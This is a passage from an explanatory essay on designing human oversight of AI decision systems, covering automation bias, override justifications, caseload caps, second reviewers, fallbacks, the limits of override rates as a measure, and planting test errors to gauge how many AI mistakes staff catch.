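Staff may resist these designs too. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. In the meal experiment, the more people trusted the AI and liked using it, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong, so a satisfaction survey would be a poor guide to which design a hospital should buy.

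*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that a delayed recommendation is still a recommendation. The computer explains its own choice and doesn't help the person weigh the alternatives. Having the nurse write down a dose first wouldn't help with the mistyped blood result either, because the nurse would probably use the same wrong figure and calculate the same overdose.

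The EDPS also suggests asking people to record their own decision before they see the computer's, where time allows, partly to detect automation bias. If a nurse writes down 5 milligrams, sees the computer's 20 and gives 20, the hospital has a record that she deferred to the computer, whereas an ordinary log would show only that she agreed with it.

### Reasons, caseloads and pauses

Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who must explain every override may let a bad output stand because they doubt they could justify changing it. Home Office officials reportedly must explain every override of the immigration tool. In the earlier example, having to write a few lines of explanation raised an official's threshold for refusing from 17% to 50%. Requiring the same explanation for agreeing would return the threshold to 17%.

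Requiring people to explain their approvals is a plausible remedy with little direct support. Sterz and colleagues present its deterrent effect as a hypothesis, and writing "I agree with the recommendation" 200 times a day doesn't show that someone thought about the cases. Asking for one fact that the computer didn't supply, such as how the patient looked, would help. At 30 seconds each, explaining 1,000 approvals would take more than eight hours, so a hospital might ask for reasons on a random tenth of them.

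A cap on caseload protects the time needed for each check. If a check takes four minutes, someone working six hours a day can do 90. The 91st order must then wait, go to another person or go through unchecked, and the organisation should decide which before the day begins. Sterz and colleagues suggest letting overseers slow the system down, so that the computer adjusts to their pace.

In a small study, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds an answer (*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*). Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of answer the AI tended to mark badly, or to concentrate on borderline marks. The study used design workshops and didn't compare different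 workloads, so it can't show where a cap on workload should be.

Software can also shorten the queue by sorting it. Sterz and colleagues describe software that gives a set of possible answers very likely to include the right one. If the set has only one answer, it goes through automatically. Otherwise a person chooses from the set, which makes the final decisions more accurate for some tasks. But the mistyped result could easily produce a set containing only a wrong dose, which would go through without anyone seeing it.

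A cap does little good if managers reward speed. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that from 2016 to 2019 compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without doing so properly, under policies and targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

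A right to pause without penalty is more modest than a right to refuse, and often more useful. The nurse only has to say that she wants to call the laboratory, not that the order is wrong. Under the rule used earlier, her threshold for refusing is 17%. If an unnecessary pause does only a quarter as much harm as a false refusal, her threshold for pausing is about 5%. A nurse who applied the rule exactly would then pause 14 of the 20 wrong orders and 76 of the 980 right ones, whereas she would refuse only 8 wrong orders and 15 right ones. Pausing helps only if somebody answers the phone, and it is useless to a pilot with seconds to respond.

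The EDPS says operators can exercise control only if they don't fear consequences for overriding. But removing the penalty may not be enough. The EDPS also describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI built to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from one that wasn't. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests first. A nurse who believes the ward's main aim is to get the doses out on time may not use her right to pause, even if nobody would punish her for it.

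### Second reviewers, practice and fallbacks

A second reviewer can increase or reduce refusals, depending on how disagreements are settled. Suppose two nurses, each like the careful nurse described earlier, judge every order independently. One alone would stop 12 of the 20 wrong orders and 49 right ones. If either nurse can stop an order, together they stop 17 wrong orders and 96 right ones. If both must object, they stop 7 wrong orders and 2 right ones.

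The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends a second person for critical decisions, working either after the first or at the same time without knowing the other's answer. Simultaneous review has an advantage, because someone who sees a colleague's signature may take less care. An organisation should also decide which cases the second person sees. Reviewing only refusals to follow the computer will prevent some mistaken refusals, but it will never find an error that the first person missed, and having to justify a refusal may discourage that person from refusing. Reviewing a sample of approvals would uncover some of those missed errors. The EDPS supports its recommendation mainly by argument and does not estimate how many extra errors a second reviewer catches.

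Regular practice without the computer is an obvious response to the loss of skill. Once a month, a nurse could work out her patients' doses by hand and have a pharmacist compare them with the computer's before anyone gives an injection. The EDPS and Sterz and colleagues instead cite evidence that exposing people to the system's mistakes during training can reduce automation bias and help them recognise similar errors later. It seems sensible to do both, since a nurse can know how the program fails without knowing what a normal dose looks like.

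Unaided practice also provides a baseline. In the meal experiment, a success rate of 27% was better than 8%, but only the results from the group without a computer showed that it was still poor. A hospital that never measures its nurses' unaided judgement can't tell whether the program has made them better or worse at spotting a bad dose.

A fallback is what people use when the system is off. Andon Market didn't have one when Luna went offline. Handing control to a person works as a fallback only if she can take it in time. Wagner cites research showing that the driver of a self-driving car needs about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to control it adequately. A car that may need help sooner than that must be able to slow down and stop by itself. The EDPS adds that designers shouldn't assume a system will hand over control when it meets a situation it can't handle,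 because it may not be able to recognise that it has.

For the blood thinner, a fallback might be a printed dosing chart, the pharmacist's telephone number, and nurses who have recently used both. The hospital could test it by switching the program off for one announced afternoon and counting the late and incorrect doses, with the pharmacist checking every dose before it reached a patient. If managers are afraid to try this for an afternoon, they would probably find it very hard to revoke the program's authority altogether.

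### Two systems with the same override rate

Organisations often judge human control by the override rate, the share of outputs that people reject or change. It is easy to calculate because the software already records every refusal. But very different systems can have the same rate, as the following invented example shows.

| For every 10,000 orders | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders | 200 (2%) | 1,000 (10%) |
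| Wrong orders refused | 180 (90%) | 150 (15%) |
| Right orders refused | About 20 (0.2%) | About 50 (0.56%) |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong orders carried out | 20 (0.2% of all orders) | 850 (8.5% of all orders) |

People carry out more than 40 times as many wrong orders from B as from A. If *p* is the share of orders that are wrong, *H* is the hit rate and *F* is the rate of false refusals, the override rate is *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*, and the share of all orders that are both wrong and carried out is *p*(1 − *H*). Many combinations of *p*, *H* and *F* give the same override rate. In B, staff rarely notice errors, but errors are so common that staff still refuse many orders.

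Reviewing the refusals wouldn't reveal the problem either. About 90% of them are justified in A and 75% in B, and a manager would probably be happy with both figures. The 850 errors are among the orders that nobody refused, which managers have the least reason to check.

Wagner's agency criterion has the same problem. He considers it highly likely that a person who very rarely disagrees with the machine has too little agency, but by that measure A does no better than B. Rare disagreement is a reason to investigate. The EDPS mentions an audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, that found officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That could mean the recommendations are good, or that officers don't question them.

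The same doubt applies to RisCanvi, a system for predicting whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. The other 82% weren't necessarily misclassified, because an 18% chance of reoffending may be high if most prisoners have a much lower one. Officials would still find the 18% figure useful, but the system doesn't show it to them.

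A high override rate doesn't prove control either. Nervous or hostile staff may refuse many correct orders, and Sterz and colleagues mention people in badly designed jobs who override outputs just to feel needed.

The refusal rate is much more informative if an independent audit has estimated how many orders are wrong. If 10% of B's orders are wrong and people refuse 2%, they catch at most a fifth of the errors, even if every refusal is justified. In A, a 2% refusal rate could mean that people catch all of A's errors.

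### Planting errors

The most direct way to learn how many errors people catch is to plant some. A hospital could change a few correct orders in ways that a careful nurse ought to notice, mix them in with the real ones and count how many she stops. Because the hospital knows which orders it changed, it can find out what she missed without waiting for a patient to be harmed.

Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection. At unpredictable intervals, the system inserts realistic fake threats into the X-ray images that baggage screeners examine, then immediately tells each screener whether she spotted one. The EDPS recommends it to keep overseers alert, since real threats are so rare that attention fades. Its briefing gives no figure for how many more real threats screeners find as a result. The experiment with 27 radiologists and the trials with doctored ChatGPT advice used the same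 principle in a simulation.

Even a small test would distinguish the two systems in the table. If each organisation planted ten errors, A's staff would catch at least five in almost every test, and B's staff would do so in about one test in a hundred. Finer comparisons need many more planted errors. A team that catches 12 of 20 might have a true hit rate from about 36% to 81%. If it catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%.

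Planting too many errors would make people unusually suspicious. If a ward plants five errors per 1,000 orders, it needs 20,000 orders to plant 100. A nurse who handles 60 orders a shift would take about 333 shifts to handle that many, while a ward with ten such nurses working each day would take about 33 days. The test can therefore give useful information about a ward within weeks, but it is poorly suited to ranking individuals.

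Staff may also learn to recognise the tests. A planted order might come at an odd time, or concern a patient who isn't on the ward, and nurses would then catch the planted errors while missing real ones. To check for this, a pharmacist could audit a sample of approved orders and compare the share of real errors that nurses catch with the share of planted ones. A large gap would suggest that the planted errors are too easy to spot.

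A nurse who notices every tenfold overdose may still miss a plausible dose based on another patient's blood result, so the hospital should plant the kinds of mistakes its program actually makes. These should include orders the program omits, because people are particularly bad at noticing what a system fails to flag. The hospital also needs to count how often staff refuse correct orders, because a team that refused everything would catch all the planted errors.

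These tests must not hurt anyone. A fake gun added to an X-ray image is harmless, but a nurse might inject a dose that was ordered only as a test. The hospital could have the syringe scanner block any planted order and then tell the nurse it was a test. The block has to be reliable, and the patient must still get the correct dose on time. Nurses might also begin to assume that the scanner will stop any wrong order. For airstrikes or prison sentences, it would be safer to plant the errors in old files that people review separately from live decisions, although people may behave differently when nothing is at stake.

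Testers should follow each planted order until it either stops for good or reaches the point of injection, even after a nurse's refusal is on record. If the computer then sends the order to a colleague who accepts it, the ward has failed the test even though the nurse passed.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and, most demanding of all, people and AI doing better together than either does alone. Switching the program off tests the ability to take over, and planted errors test detection. Testing the third requires comparing the ward's results with those of the program alone and the nurses alone, on cases where the right dose is independently known. A ward could be good at catching planted errors and still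 fail this comparison because its nurses refuse too many correct doses.

Tests with planted errors give more accurate results if staff aren't punished for missing them. A nurse who could lose her job for missing a planted error would have a strong reason to learn how to tell planted errors from real ones. When an operator misses an alert, the EDPS wants organisations to ask why the system left her so many to handle. If a ward catches only 15% of planted errors, the hospital can likewise ask whether nurses had enough time and whether anything on the screen could have revealed the errors.

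Some overrides are almost impossible to test realistically. Perimeter's duty officers could practise with a simulated attack, but their answers would be poor evidence of what they would do in a real one if they knew it was an exercise, and keeping that from them might start a war.
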